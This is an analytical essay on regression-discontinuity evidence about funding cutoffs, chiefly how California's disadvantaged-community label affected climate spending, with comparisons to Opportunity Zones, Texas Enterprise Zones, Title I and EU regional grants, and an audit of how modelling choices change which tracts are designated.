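The $4.09 billion total is uncertain. It would be about two-fifths of the nearly $10 billion that USC Dornsife (2024) reports for the whole state over a decade. A chart in the preprint's supplement shows only $2.6 billion for designated tracts from 2017 to 2021, though it may count only money earmarked for those tracts. If $2.6 billion were the full total, a 104% increase would account for $1.3 billion, not $2.08 billion.

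### Money recorded only by district

The funding data have a more serious problem. The state records some projects by assembly district, the area that elects one member of the lower house, rather than by tract. To include these projects, Huynh and colleagues had to decide which tracts got the money. They divided any part marked as benefiting disadvantaged communities among the district's designated tracts, and did the same for the other priority groups. They gave the rest to non-priority tracts, up to the amount that priority tracts had received, and split anything left over equally.

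Suppose a district has 40 designated tracts and 60 others with no priority status, and $7 million of a $10 million project is recorded as benefiting disadvantaged communities. In the data, each designated tract gets $175,000 and each of the others gets $50,000, a jump of 250% at the cutoff.

The jump may be real, since the agency may have spent the $7 million evenly across the 40 tracts. But it may have spent all of it in the ten with the highest scores, and then a tract at the 76th percentile would have received nothing even though the data show $175,000. The rule assigns the same amount to every designated tract in a district, whether it ranks at the 76th percentile or the 99th. The comparison at the cutoff therefore includes the average difference between designated and undesignated places, which regression discontinuity is meant to exclude.

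Measuring funding in logarithms makes this problem worse, because an increase from $50,000 to $175,000 counts as much as one from $5 million to $17.5 million. If many tracts have no project of their own and receive only a share of district money, the rule for dividing that money could account for a good part of the estimate.

None of the checks rules this out. Changing the bandwidth, the shape of the lines or the adjustments doesn't alter the funding figures, and matching uses the same figures. Removing rail excludes one kind of project, and restricting the data to version 3.0 selects projects by the list they followed, but neither removes the district money. The supplement doesn't give the district money's share of the total, so the size of the problem is hard to judge.

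The missing check is to repeat the analysis using only projects that name a tract. If the jump stayed near 104%, the worry would mostly disappear. For now, it seems likely that the label increased funding near the cutoff, because it determines eligibility for some programmes and earns points in others. The interval of 62% to 145% greatly understates the uncertainty about the size of the increase, because it accounts for chance variation but not for the choice of rule.

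### From the cutoff to 2,007 tracts

Only about 300 designated tracts, or 15% of the total, rank within 3.86 points above the cutoff. The $2.08 billion figure is based on the assumption that the label had the same proportional effect on the other 85%.

The effect could be smaller for a tract at the 97th percentile than for one near the 75th-percentile cutoff, because tracts that far above it probably attract more climate money anyway, and programmes that reserve funds for the top 10% would still favour them without the cutoff. It could also be larger, if agencies that must spend in designated tracts look first for the worst-off among them. Data from around the cutoff can't show which is right. Widening the bandwidth to ten points raises the estimate from 104% to 117%, but the data still extend only to the 85th percentile.

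Converting percentages to dollars raises another problem. A regression on logarithms gives every tract equal weight, so a tract that goes from $20,000 to $40,000 counts as much as one that goes from $10 million to $20 million. But most of the dollars are in the few tracts with large projects. If the label doubles small grants but a rail depot or block of flats would have been built regardless, a dollar total calculated from the average percentage will be far too high, even though the percentage is right.

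Huynh and colleagues made a similar calculation for 400 tracts that would gain the label under a different version of the index. They estimated that these tracts would have received another $632 million ($377 million to $881 million), or $1.58 million each. That is about 50% more than the estimated gain for tracts that have the label. The percentage increase is the same for both groups, so the difference comes from their starting amounts. This implies that the 400 tracts already had about $1.5 million each, while the designated tracts would have had about $1 million each without the label. A few large projects may explain the higher starting amount, and the label probably would not have doubled funding for those projects.

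A cutoff can also affect places on both sides by changing how people behave. *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs* (2026) separates the effect of getting a benefit at a cutoff from the effect of having the cutoff at all. A scholarship with a minimum grade may make students work harder even if the money has no effect on those who just qualify, and a conventional regression discontinuity would miss that. Under a community designation, housing developers can look for sites inside the boundary, and a city may prepare applications for a designated district that it would otherwise have neglected.

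The paper proposes measuring both effects by assigning people at random to a high or low threshold, or by using thresholds that differ between groups. California's main cutoff has stayed at 25% since 2014, so it provides little variation of this kind.

### Gains and losses in a fixed fund

Designating a tract as disadvantaged doesn't make the auctions raise more money, so any extra dollar the tract gets from the climate fund as a result would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

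Suppose a fund would split $600,000 equally between two similar tracts, but designating one as disadvantaged shifts $100,000 to it from the other. The designated tract then gets $400,000 and the other gets $200,000. Comparing the two at the cutoff would suggest that designation increased funding by 100%, when it actually raised the designated tract's funding by 33% and cut the other's by 33%.

A quarter of California's tracts had the label, so the loss could be shared among three times as many other tracts. If every tract would otherwise get the same amount, and designated tracts gain a proportion g that comes evenly from the others, each of the others loses g ÷ 3. Designated tracts get 2.04 times as much as the others when (1 + g) ÷ (1 − g/3) = 2.04, which gives g = 0.62. Under these assumptions, the label would have raised designated tracts' funding by 62% and cut other tracts' funding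 by 21%. If the true ratio is 2.83, the figures are 94% and 31%.

On a total of $4.09 billion, these gains come to about $1.6 billion and $2.0 billion. Converting the coefficient raises the published figure, allowing for a fixed fund lowers it, and under these assumptions the two corrections nearly cancel out. The assumptions are crude, because tracts don't start equal and the losses probably don't fall evenly. If a developer moves a housing project from a tract at the 74th percentile to one at the 76th, the whole loss falls just below the cutoff, where it makes the gap look largest.

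The legislature wanted to move money towards disadvantaged communities, and a large funding gap at the cutoff suggests that it did. The preprint describes the $2.08 billion as "additional funding", which is true for the tracts above the cutoff but not for California as a whole. Likewise, designating 400 more tracts wouldn't produce another $632 million for the state, because most of that money would have to come from other tracts, designated or not.

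Many tracts just below the cutoff qualify for the smaller set-asides for low-income communities. The estimate therefore measures what the disadvantaged-community label adds to whatever status a tract would have had anyway. The difference might be greater if the comparison were with tracts that had no priority status.

### Other studies of the California cutoff

No other published study appears to have estimated the cutoff's effect on tract funding, and none seems to have used the cutoff to measure effects on pollution, health or house prices. The closest work is Vaze's thesis on whether counties that received more climate money became more likely to support environmental ballot measures.

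For each county, Vaze counted the tracts just above and just below the cutoffs of versions 2.0 and 3.0. If tracts this close to a cutoff fall above or below it by chance, the share above it should affect a county's funding but be unrelated to its politics. Vaze used that share to predict funding and compared the predictions with votes in 2016, 2018 and 2022. Higher predicted funding was associated with less support for a ban on plastic bags and more support for repealing a fuel tax, the opposite of what Vaze expected. No result held after adjusting for the share of Black, Hispanic and Indigenous residents.

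These results are weak evidence of the effect of designation. Each regression has 268 observations, but California has 58 counties and each measure went to the voters once, so the same vote must appear several times, in some cases apparently paired with funding that arrived after it. Vaze also applied Huynh and colleagues' bandwidth of 3.86 to raw scores, although they had measured it in percentile ranks. Vaze credits them with finding no bunching at the cutoff and no differences in the indicators across it, but the preprint reports neither test.

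Research on pollution hasn't isolated the effect of the cutoff. Hernandez-Cortes and Meng (2020), in *Do Environmental Markets Cause Environmental Injustice?*, tested the effect of permit trading by studying how the pollution gap between disadvantaged and other communities changed after the carbon market opened in 2013. OEHHA modelled the benefits of the fund's projects and estimates that Hispanic Californians, who are 39% of the population, get 23.4% of the reduction in early deaths, while White Californians, who are 37%, get 53%. The agency thinks age differences may explain part of this. Its analysis doesn't compare tracts on either side of the cutoff, so it can't show what would have happened without the label.

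Another student thesis, Buckley (2019), tested whether CalEnviroScreen's pollution measures were related to the prices of homes sold in Sacramento County in 2016. It does not examine the cutoff either.

The cutoff's effect on health would be harder to study than its effect on funding. About $208 per resident over four years, some of it spent on buses that run through several tracts, may be too little to produce a visible change in asthma. And because other laws and programmes use the same list, researchers couldn't attribute a jump in health at the 75th percentile to the climate fund alone.

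There also appears to be no cutoff study of versions 4.0 or 5.0. The version 4.0 list took effect on 1 July 2022, according to CalEPA's *Preliminary Designation of Disadvantaged Communities*, so several years of spending data should exist. But that list includes 307 tracts carried over from the previous one. If half of them are among the about 300 tracts that rank within four points below the cutoff, about half of the comparison group is itself designated as disadvantaged.

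Researchers can account for carried-over tracts with a fuzzy regression discontinuity, which divides the jump in funding by the jump in the probability of having the label. If the probability rises from 50% to 100% at the cutoff and log funding rises by 0.4, the estimated effect of the label on log funding is 0.8. It is simpler to look only at tracts that weren't on the 2017 list. Carry-over can't apply to them, so the cutoff is sharp again, but the estimate covers only newly designated places. The same approach could work for version 5.0, which has 436 carried-over tracts, once agencies have spent enough money under the new list.

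## What cutoffs did in other funding programmes

In other funding programmes with cutoffs, grants usually reach the places that qualify, although other funders sometimes cut back in response. Tax breaks work only if investors respond, and cutoff studies have mostly failed to detect extra investment, partly because their estimates are imprecise. There is even less evidence that residents end up better off.

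The table shows the rules behind these studies. A block group is part of a census tract, and in Texas it typically has about 1,200 residents.

| Programme | What the rule measures | Cutoff | Effect of passing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Opportunity Zones (first round) | A tract's poverty rate, or its median family income relative to the area's | Poverty of at least 20%, or income of at most 80% | The state governor may choose the tract |
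| US New Markets Tax Credit | The same | The same | Approved funds can earn a tax credit by investing there |
| Texas Enterprise Zones | A block group's poverty rate | At least 20% | The block group becomes a zone automatically |
| US Title I school funding | A school's share of poor pupils | Set locally | The school can receive federal money |
| EU regional funds | A region's GDP per head relative to the EU average | Below 75% | The region qualifies for the largest grants |

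### When passing the cutoff only makes a label possible

The 2017 federal tax law created Opportunity Zones. Anyone who makes a capital gain, for example by selling shares, can put off the tax by moving the gain into a fund that invests in the zones. An investor who stays in the fund for ten years pays no tax on the investment's growth. NBER's *Employment Outcomes in Opportunity Zones* counts 8,764 zones and puts the lost tax at $8.2 billion from 2020 to 2024. That is about $936,000 per zone, not far from the $1.04 million per tract that California's label was estimated to add over four years.

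Governors could designate up to a quarter of their state's eligible tracts, so most eligible tracts didn't become zones. Meeting the eligibility cutoff raised a tract's chance of becoming a zone but didn't guarantee it, which makes the design fuzzy. The Texas rule gives a sharp design because it turns every qualifying block group into a zone.

Suppose 1 in 100 tracts just below the line becomes a zone, through some exception, and 13 in 100 just above it do. If becoming a zone brings a tract an extra $1 million, the average gain is $10,000 below the line and $130,000 above it. The $120,000 difference is the effect of being eligible. To get the effect of being a zone, researchers divide this difference by the jump in the chance of becoming one, as they could for California's later lists. Here that is $120,000 ÷ 0.12, or $1 million. The division also magnifies errors, so if the estimated effect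 of eligibility could be off by $100,000 in either direction, the estimated effect of being a zone could be off by more than $800,000. The result applies only to tracts near the line that became zones because they crossed it.

The method assumes that crossing the cutoff matters only because of the designation. That is doubtful for Opportunity Zones, because the New Markets Tax Credit uses the same two tests, and a tract that qualifies for one programme can usually attract money from the other.

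### Investment near the Opportunity Zone cutoff

Corinth and Feldman (2023), in *The Impact of Opportunity Zones on Private Investment and Economic Activity*, studied tracts across the country on both sides of the cutoff. To reduce the overlap with the older credit's effects, they measured the change in investment in each tract, which removes any effect that was constant over time.

A tract could qualify on poverty or on income, so they combined the two into one running variable:

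r = the larger of (P − 20) ÷ 20 and (0.8M − I) ÷ 0.8M

P is the tract's poverty rate in percent, I is its median family income, and M is the median for the area. Each part measures how far the tract is past one threshold, as a proportion of that threshold. For example, suppose a tract has 18% poverty and an income of $70,000 in an area where the median is $80,000. The income threshold is $64,000. The two parts are −0.10 and −0.09, so r is −0.09 and the tract narrowly fails to qualify. If its income were $60,000, the second part would be 0.06 and the tract would qualify.

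The poverty and income figures came from a survey that the Census Bureau had published before Congress passed the law, so nobody could have adjusted them to make a tract qualify. A test found no bunching of tracts at the eligibility cutoff. Tracts just above the cutoff were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to become zones than tracts just below.

Corinth and Feldman's main outcome was sales of shops, offices and industrial buildings, mostly for more than $2.5 million. They compared average annual sales in 2019–22 with those in 2014–17. They estimated that eligibility reduced the number of sales by 0.6% and their value by 2.4%, but neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero. The upper bounds of the 95% confidence intervals are increases of 15.4% in number and 29.7% in value.

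The study describes these effects as economically small. That is fair for the central estimates of the effect of eligibility, which would be the relevant ones if Congress were considering a slightly looser cutoff. But crossing the line raised a tract's chance of becoming a zone by only about 12 percentage points, so the effect of actually becoming a zone could be much larger. Dividing the upper limits by 0.12 gives increases of roughly 130% in the number of sales and 250% in their value. The study therefore can't rule out that becoming a zone doubled commercial investment in a tract near the line.

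Sales are also an indirect measure of what the tax break rewards. To qualify, a fund has to put a property to a new use or improve it substantially, and many of the recorded buyers may have done neither. When Corinth and Feldman looked only at purchases meant for redevelopment, the estimates were negative and again not significant. They also used MasterCard data on new businesses, small-business loans and consumer spending, and found no significant change in any.

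Apartment buildings are a possible exception. Eligibility had no significant effect on apartment sales either when averaged over 2019–22. In the year-by year estimates, it appeared to raise their number by 39% and their value by 51% in 2018, and their value by 29% in 2022. Some effect is plausible because the funds invest in housing most often. But the 39% increase is doubtful. Divided by 0.12, it would mean that becoming a zone more than quadrupled the number of apartment sales in 2018, although the Treasury published the final list only in July of that year. Separate tests for many years and property types will produce some significant results by chance. For instance, office investment jumps at the eligibility cutoff in 2016, before the programme existed.

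*Do Place-based Capital Investment Policies Influence Public Safety* (Mitre-Becerril, 2025) used the same running variable in 31 large American cities. The main estimates cover 2,519 tracts near the cutoff, or 3,833 with a wider bandwidth. Crossing the cutoff raised a tract's chance of becoming a zone by only 6 to 9 percentage points, so dividing by that small increase magnifies errors even more.

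None of the cutoff estimates for investment, building permits, rents, incomes, poverty, unemployment or crime was significant, but some were imprecise. With the narrower bandwidth and straight-line fits, the estimated effect of a zone on private equity investment in local businesses was −$0.5 million (95% interval about −$7.2 million to $6.1 million), compared with an average of about $1.6 million for these tracts. The estimated effect on poverty was a fall of 1.5 percentage points, with an interval from a fall of 9.3 to a rise of 6.3. The average tract in this group had a poverty rate of 15%, so the study could have missed a fall to 10%.

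Mitre-Becerril also compared changes from before to after 2018 in the zones with those in eligible tracts that governors hadn't chosen. By this method, private equity investment rose by about half a million dollars a year per zone, and cities issued about 2.7 more building and planning permits. When the comparison was limited to eligible tracts next to the zones, both estimates fell by more than half and were no longer significant. These comparisons have much larger samples than cutoff studies, but their results depend on why governors chose some tracts over others.

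### What the governors were choosing

Governors tended to choose poorer tracts, but they also favoured tracts where developers were already planning to build. Federal Reserve economists Glancy, Kurtzman and Loewenstein (2026) showed this in *CRE Development Potential and the Selection of Opportunity Zones*, using records of commercial and apartment projects. The records start when a developer has hired an architect and design work has begun, before anyone applies for a permit, so the economists could see what developers had planned before the governors made their choices.

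From 2018 to 2023, zones had 0.47 more construction starts per tract than other eligible tracts in the same state, which averaged 0.61. The gap fell to 0.17 when Glancy and colleagues adjusted for projects planned before 2018, and to 0.15 after further adjustments. About two-thirds of the gap therefore reflected the governors' choice of tracts, since a zone can look successful if construction was already about to start there when the governor chose it.

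Some of the remaining gap may have the same cause, because governors knew things about local prospects that aren't in any database. Glancy and colleagues modelled the governors' choices to allow for this and estimated that becoming a zone raised construction by about 13%, with a 95% interval from almost zero to about 25%. The result depends on how much tracts' potential varied in ways that governors could see but researchers couldn't. If it varied about one and a half times as much as the model estimates, the effect disappears.

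The 13% estimate is compatible with Corinth and Feldman's result. If becoming a zone raises investment by 13%, and crossing the cutoff raises the chance of becoming one by 12 percentage points, average investment should jump by only about 1.6% at the cutoff. Their study had little chance of detecting an effect that small. The two papers measure building starts and property sales, respectively, but the same arithmetic applies to both. The evidence so far best supports a modest effect in the zones.

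States differed in what they wanted from the programme. Glancy and colleagues had GPT-5.2, a language model, read each state's published criteria and score from 1 to 5 how much the state had considered investment opportunities. Texas, which cited chronic unemployment, low population density and recent disasters, scored 1. Indiana, which looked for growing industries and likely investment, scored 5. The estimated gain in construction was 0.06 starts per zone in states that scored 1 and 0.22 in states that scored 5.

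According to the model, most of that difference again comes from selection. If every governor had ignored investment potential, the average poverty rate in the zones would have been 37%, and the programme would have added 0.09 construction starts per zone. If every governor had considered only investment potential, the average poverty rate would have been 26%, and the programme would have added 0.15 starts per zone. Choosing the poorer places would therefore have meant about one fewer construction start for every 17 zones. That seems a modest loss if the aim is to help poor places, since the poverty rate in the chosen tracts would have been 11 points higher. The small gains in both cases also suggest that the tax break doesn't lead to much construction in either kind of place.

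California's formula leaves no room for this kind of choice, which makes it much easier to find out whether the label works.

### The 2025 law and the new map

Congress made Opportunity Zones permanent in 2025, in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, and tightened the eligibility rules. To qualify on income, a tract must now have a median income at or below 70% of the area median, down from 80%. A tract with at least 20% poverty can still qualify, unless its median income is above 125% of the area median. Tracts can no longer qualify by bordering a zone, though few had done so.

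Glancy and colleagues simulated the new rules with the governors' preferences unchanged. Average poverty in the zones rose by 2 or 3 percentage points, and the programme's effect fell by 0.01 or 0.02 construction starts per zone. A stricter cutoff loses slightly more construction than a change in governors' priorities that reaches equally poor places, because the cutoff excludes moderately poor tracts with unusually good prospects, which a governor who cares more about poverty can still choose.

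Governors can again choose up to 25% of eligible tracts, according to Lettieri, Fikri and Lyons of the Economic Innovation Group, which supports the programme. Fewer tracts are eligible this time, so there will be fewer zones. Fikri and He (2026), from the same group, expected eligibility to depend on census survey data for 2020 to 2024. Governors began nominating tracts on 1 July 2026, and the zones that the Treasury certifies take effect on 1 January 2027. They last until the end of 2036, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Opportunity Zones Round Two Selection Process*, and a new selection will follow every ten years.

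Most of the 2018 zones keep their status until the end of 2028, so the two maps overlap for two years. This overlap complicates any study of the new cutoff, in the same way that carried-over tracts do in California.

They should also have better data. The Real Deal's *Opportunity zones got billions in tax breaks* (2026) reported that there was still no public national record of where the first round's investment had gone, and that only Ohio had tracked it. The new law requires the Treasury to report the amount of investment each year and, from 2031, to compare conditions in zones with those elsewhere, according to Fed Communities' *Opportunity Zones 2.0 will offer place-based investment in low-income communities*. A simple comparison would repeat the problem Glancy and colleagues found unless it allowed for what developers had already planned.

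### Texas, where the label was automatic

Texas has the clearest evidence that an economic zone helped residents. From 2003, every block group with a poverty rate of at least 20% in the 2000 census automatically became an Enterprise Zone, without an application or a decision by officials. Freedman (2012), in *Targeted Business Incentives and Local Labor Markets*, compared 995 block groups with poverty rates between 18% and 22%. The study left out places that had become zones by other routes.

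The label affected which workers a subsidised firm had an incentive to hire, but didn't give money to the block group. Firms nominated by a local government could apply to the state for sales-tax refunds, usually of up to $1.25 million over five years. A firm inside a zone had to draw at least 25% of its new employees from zone residents or other disadvantaged people, compared with 35% for a firm outside. Only 45% of the subsidised firms that Freedman could map were in a zone, though 85% were within five kilometres of one.

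The results fit those incentives. The number of employed residents grew 1% to 2% a year faster in block groups just above the line. In one of the fullest versions of the analysis, the estimate was 1.9%, with a 95% interval from about 0.5% to 3.3%. Most of the gain was in jobs paying less than $40,000 a year. The number of jobs located in the zones may also have grown faster, by 4.7% a year in the same version, but the interval runs from about −3.5% to 13%. Freedman also repeated the analysis with the cutoff set at each percentage point from 10% to 30%, and resident employment rose significantly only at the real cutoff.

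The estimate for residents holds for windows of up to ten percentage points around the cutoff, but it falls to 0.5% when the window runs from 10% to 30% poverty, and almost to zero when it covers the whole state. Freedman attributes the drop to comparing zones with richer places that would have grown anyway.

The size of the effect is harder to accept than its direction. Freedman calculates a cost of about $6,500 per job, which is low for a programme of this kind. The calculation assumes that local governments spent as much as the state, and that employment rose by 1% a year, or about 5,200 jobs, in 994 zones with poverty rates up to 25%. But the subsidised firms had pledged only about 13,000 new jobs in the whole state over two years. Residents of those 994 zones would have had to fill about 80% of those jobs, even though Texas had nearly 3,600 zones of this type and firms could meet the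 rules with a much smaller share of disadvantaged workers. The estimate is probably too high unless employed people moved into the zones or other local firms also hired more.

House values also rose about 11% more in the zones, with an interval from roughly zero to 24%, and the share of empty homes fell by four percentage points. Higher prices benefit homeowners, but owners lived in fewer than 60% of the homes near the cutoff, and tenants may have paid more rent for the same flat. Poverty and median income did not change significantly.

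The New Markets Tax Credit has produced somewhat similar results. Freedman studied it separately using its income cutoff, through which most eligible tracts qualify. Corinth and Feldman report that he found modest increases in home values and modest falls in poverty and unemployment, some of which may be due to different people moving in. They also cite a survey of people involved in the subsidised projects, which suggested that 30% to 40% of the projects wouldn't have happened without the credit. The rest might have gone ahead in some form, so much of the subsidy may have paid for investment that would have happened anyway. Another study they cite found that employment in eligible areas grew in retail and manufacturing but fell in other sectors.

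### Grants that replace other money

A government can ensure a grant reaches a particular place, but it can't easily stop other funders from spending less there. Title I, the main federal programme for schools with many poor pupils, is the standard example. Wilbert van der Klaauw studied New York City's public schools in 1993, 1997 and 2001, comparing schools on either side of the poverty cutoff for Title I money. He found that the programme hadn't improved pupils' results and may have made them worse in the first two of those years.

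One possible reason for such disappointing results is that the money didn't add much to what schools had. Nora Gordon studied Title I spending by school districts and found that extra federal money at first came on top of local money, but that within three years local governments had substantially reduced their own contributions.

Suppose a school gets $500 per pupil in federal money for being above a cutoff, and the city then gives it $400 less per pupil than it otherwise would have. A study of federal grants would find a $500 jump at the cutoff, while a study of the school's whole budget would find a $100 jump. Federal law requires Title I money to add to local money, not replace it. The rule is hard to enforce because nobody can observe what the city would have spent otherwise.

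The same problem affects the California estimate that the disadvantaged-community label raised a tract's funding by 104%. That figure counts only money from the climate fund. If a city spends a climate grant on a bus line it would have funded anyway, the label changes who pays for the bus line but doesn't improve service for residents. To test for this, researchers would have to add up all public spending in each tract, which is much harder than using the fund's own records.

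The European Union's regional grants seem to have done better. Regions with GDP per head below 75% of the EU average qualified for a programme called Objective 1, which paid for things such as roads, training and business support. There were a few exceptions, so this is also a fuzzy design. Sascha Becker, Peter Egger and Maximilian von Ehrlich studied three budget periods from 1989 to 2006 in *Going NUTS* (2010). They found that the grants raised growth in GDP per head by roughly 1.6 percentage points, but didn't raise employment growth.

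The effect varied widely between regions. In a later paper, the same authors estimated that only about 30% of the regions, those with better-educated workers and better government, turned the grants into faster growth in income per head. Programmes that send money to the most disadvantaged places may therefore be funding those least able to use it well. This is a reason to pay for staff and training along with the project, as California does on a small scale through its technical assistance programmes.

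A European region is also much larger than a census tract. It often has more than a million people, most of whom work there, so growth is likely to reach many of them as wages or public services. Most residents of a census tract work outside it, and a new office block in the tract may employ none of them.

The federal Justice40 label would be a closer comparison with California's, since it also applied to tracts and directed grants. A cutoff study could adapt Corinth and Feldman's running variable. The federal checklist requires a tract to pass both a burden threshold and an income threshold, so the distance for each burden is the smaller of the two margins. The tract's running variable is the largest of these distances. For example, a tract at the 92nd percentile for diesel and the 70th for low income, with thresholds at 90 and 65, has margins of 2 and 5. If no other burden gives a larger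 distance, its running variable is 2.

The outcome of Justice40 would be harder to measure. The initiative aimed to direct 40% of the benefits of certain federal spending to disadvantaged communities, and agencies had to define what counted as a benefit. President Trump ended it in January 2025, about two years after the first final version of the list, so agencies had little time to award and spend grants under it.

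### Why a tax break is a weaker lever than a grant

Programme design explains some of the variation in results. A government can reserve a grant for certain tracts, but with a tax break, investors choose where the money goes, and a zone that attracts none of them gets nothing. Corinth and Feldman cite tax records showing that only about 37% of Opportunity Zones had received any investment from the special funds by the end of 2020.

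The Opportunity Zone tax break is also worth most to projects that would make money anyway. Mitre-Becerril gives the example of $100,000 invested in 2018 that grows by 7% a year. After ten years it is worth $196,715, and the investor owes no tax on the growth of $96,715 or on $15,000 of the original gain. At a tax rate of 20%, the investor saves about $22,300, ignoring the value of paying the rest of the tax later. If the investment doesn't grow, the saving is $3,000. The New Markets Tax Credit is worth up to 39% of the amount invested, or $39,000 in this example, even if the project makes no profit.

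According to Mitre-Becerril, fund managers told federal auditors that the tax break wasn't generous enough to make an unprofitable project worthwhile, but that it made profitable ones more attractive.

Lettieri, Ozimek and Glasner, also of the Economic Innovation Group, defend this feature of the programme. They argue that a policy meant to attract private capital should encourage investors to look for unrealised potential in poor places, and shouldn't be limited to projects with "zero underlying market logic". They have a point, since a building nobody wants to rent does little for a neighbourhood. Glancy and colleagues also cite work by the same three authors that attributes significant increases in new housing to the zones. But a tax break that rewards profitable projects will inevitably go to many that would have happened there anyway, and these add to the Treasury's costs without adding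 to the programme's benefits.

The first federal Empowerment Zones, which Congress created in 1993, offered tax incentives for employers and large block grants that local governments could spend on social services and other investments. A Cato Institute article suggests that these zones may have created more jobs than later ones because of the grants. Researchers compared the zones with places that had applied and lost, so the evidence doesn't come from a cutoff. It is suggestive, but the early zones also differed from later ones in other ways.

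### Whether residents gain

More investment in a neighbourhood doesn't necessarily help the people who live there. A study has to measure what happens to residents, which is difficult because most data describe places. If poor tenants leave a tract and better-paid people replace them, its poverty rate falls and its employment rises, although none of the original residents is better off.

Most of the evidence does not show that Opportunity Zones helped residents. Corinth and Feldman cite a 2023 study that found no significant effect on residents' employment, wages or poverty after accounting for earlier trends. Another study found that employment grew 2 to 4 percentage points faster in the zones. Both findings could be right if the new jobs went to people living outside the zones, though the studies also used different data and comparison groups. Mitre-Becerril found no consistent effect on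 crime or calls to the police.

The Texas programme probably did better because its rules covered whom a firm hired. A firm could put its warehouse wherever suited the business and still had a reason to employ people from the zones. Most other programmes reward a firm for its location and leave it free to hire anyone. A climate fund could do the same as Texas by requiring contractors to hire from designated tracts, instead of counting a project as a benefit mainly because of where it is.

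A label can also do harm. In 2015 France replaced its list of deprived urban areas with about 1,500 "priority neighbourhoods", chosen mainly by a cutoff on residents' incomes. Manon Garrouste and Miren Lafourcade compared areas that the new rules included with areas they left out, and found that public middle schools in newly labelled neighbourhoods lost pupils. Parents seem to have taken the label as a sign that the schools were bad and sent their children elsewhere. California's label may carry less stigma, since it refers to pollution as well as poverty and few parents are likely to look it up. Funding data alone can't show whether it does, because they would also make the French label look like a success.

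Researchers could get a better answer by following the same people for several years, including those who move away, and comparing people who lived just above a cutoff with people just below it. Tax and benefit records would allow this for income and employment, and medical records for asthma. The effects of grants as small as California's might still not show up.

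## How modelling choices change who is designated

In their audit of CalEnviroScreen 4.0, Huynh and colleagues estimated that about one California census tract in six could have gained or lost the disadvantaged-community label if OEHHA had made other plausible choices in building the index. Their copy of the index matched the official one, so any change in the list had to come from the step they had altered.

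The researchers were looking for allocative harm, which occurs when a system unfairly withholds resources from some groups or places. A formula can cause such harm without anyone intending it. If two methods are equally reasonable but only one designates a neighbourhood as disadvantaged, the choice between them could be worth about $1 million to that neighbourhood over four years, based on the researchers' estimate of the label's effect on funding.

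### Eight versions of the index

Huynh and colleagues varied three steps. They replaced percentile ranks with z-scores, which preserve the distances between tracts. They averaged the pollution and population halves instead of multiplying them. They also added federal survey-based estimates of asthma, heart disease, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), chronic kidney disease and cancer. Applying or omitting each change gives eight versions, including the official one.

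| Indicators converted to | Two halves | Extra health measures | Share of all tracts that change status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile ranks | Multiplied | No | Official version |
| Percentile ranks | Averaged | No | 1.4% |
| Percentile ranks | Multiplied | Yes | 4.3% |
| Percentile ranks | Averaged | Yes | 4.8% |
| Z-scores | Multiplied | No | 5.4% |
| Z-scores | Multiplied | Yes | 7.9% |
| Z-scores | Averaged | No | 8.4% |
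| Z-scores | Averaged | Yes | 9.8% |
| Any of the seven alternatives | | | 16.1% |

The choice between adding and multiplying the two halves of the score, which OEHHA defends at length, has the smallest effect by itself, changing the status of about 110 tracts. Using z-scores instead of ranks has a larger effect, and the two changes together affect more tracts than the sum of their separate effects. This is probably because ranks keep either half of the score from becoming extreme. With z-scores, one half can be extreme, and averaging the halves can then put a tract on the list almost entirely because of that half.

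The changes are larger than these percentages suggest, because only a quarter of tracts are designated. Two lists with no tract in common would differ on only 50% of tracts, and two lists drawn at random would differ on 37.5%. Every version designates the same number of tracts, so half of the changes are losses. The 9.8% in the table therefore means that 4.9% of all tracts lose their designation, or about one designated tract in five.

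The 16.1% is roughly 1,300 tracts. If half of them are on the official list, nearly a third of designated tracts would lose their designation under at least one alternative, though no single alternative changes that many. The 16.1% is the share of tracts whose status depends on the choice of method, not the share that the official method gets wrong.

Piedmont Exedra's *California’s polluted communities could miss out on billions under state’s flawed system* quotes Huynh as saying that ten experts asked to design such an index would probably produce "10 very different algorithms". The audit's alternatives differ less than that suggests. Even the one furthest from the official version keeps about four-fifths of the list, and OEHHA's update from version 4.0 to 5.0 changed the top quarter about as much.

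### Which tracts move

The researchers took each tract's highest and lowest rank across the versions and modelled how that range depends on its official rank. A tract at the cutoff could move by 44 percentile ranks, compared with 18 for a tract at the 95th percentile. These are the widths of 95% prediction intervals, so most tracts near the cutoff move less. A tract at the 95th percentile that fell by the full 18 ranks would still be at 77 and keep its designation. The most disadvantaged tracts are therefore designated under almost any version, and the choice of method mostly affects which other tracts are included.

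Part of the difference is that a tract near the top has little room to rise. It is also likely to score high on most indicators, so it ranks high however OEHHA combines them. A tract at the cutoff more often scores high on some indicators and low on others, so its rank depends on which count most.

Huynh and colleagues report that even tracts in the bottom 5% of the official ranking could qualify under a slightly different model. Z-scores are the most likely reason. A tract might be 20 standard deviations above average for toxic releases, because of one large plant, and half a standard deviation below average on the other seven exposure indicators. Its average z-score for exposures would be 2.06, while a tract one standard deviation above average on all eight would get 1.0. Percentile ranks would reverse the order, giving the first tract roughly 40 and the second roughly 84 if the less extreme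 values follow a bell curve.

Huynh and colleagues also removed each of the four components in turn. Removing exposures changed the status of 16.9% of tracts, compared with 8.1% for socioeconomic factors, 7.7% for sensitive populations and 7.4% for environmental effects.

Exposures come first, even though the socioeconomic indicators have more influence on the ranking, probably because of what remains after each group is removed. Without socioeconomic factors, the population half still contains asthma, heart disease and low birth weight, which tend to be high in the same poor tracts. Removing exposures leaves the pollution half with only indicators such as cleanup sites and impaired streams, which normally make up a third of it and are a poor substitute for measures of air quality.

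The researchers ran this test because the label directs money to such different purposes. They sorted the funded projects into six categories, including transit, housing and farming, and suggested that pollution may not be the best guide to where affordable housing or farm subsidies should go. That is a reasonable argument for using different indices for different programmes. The test is less useful as a measure of the present index's uncertainty, because CalEPA couldn't ignore pollution or social conditions under Senate Bill 535's criteria.

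### Who loses when the index adds a disease

Adding a health measure can remove the designation from tracts whose residents are sicker than average. Version 4.0 had three health indicators, so low birth weight, which disproportionately affects Black infants, made up a third of its component. Adding indicators reduces that share. Cancer also disproportionately affects Black people, but to a lesser extent, and Huynh and colleagues found that tracts with large Black populations would lose their designation if such measures were added.

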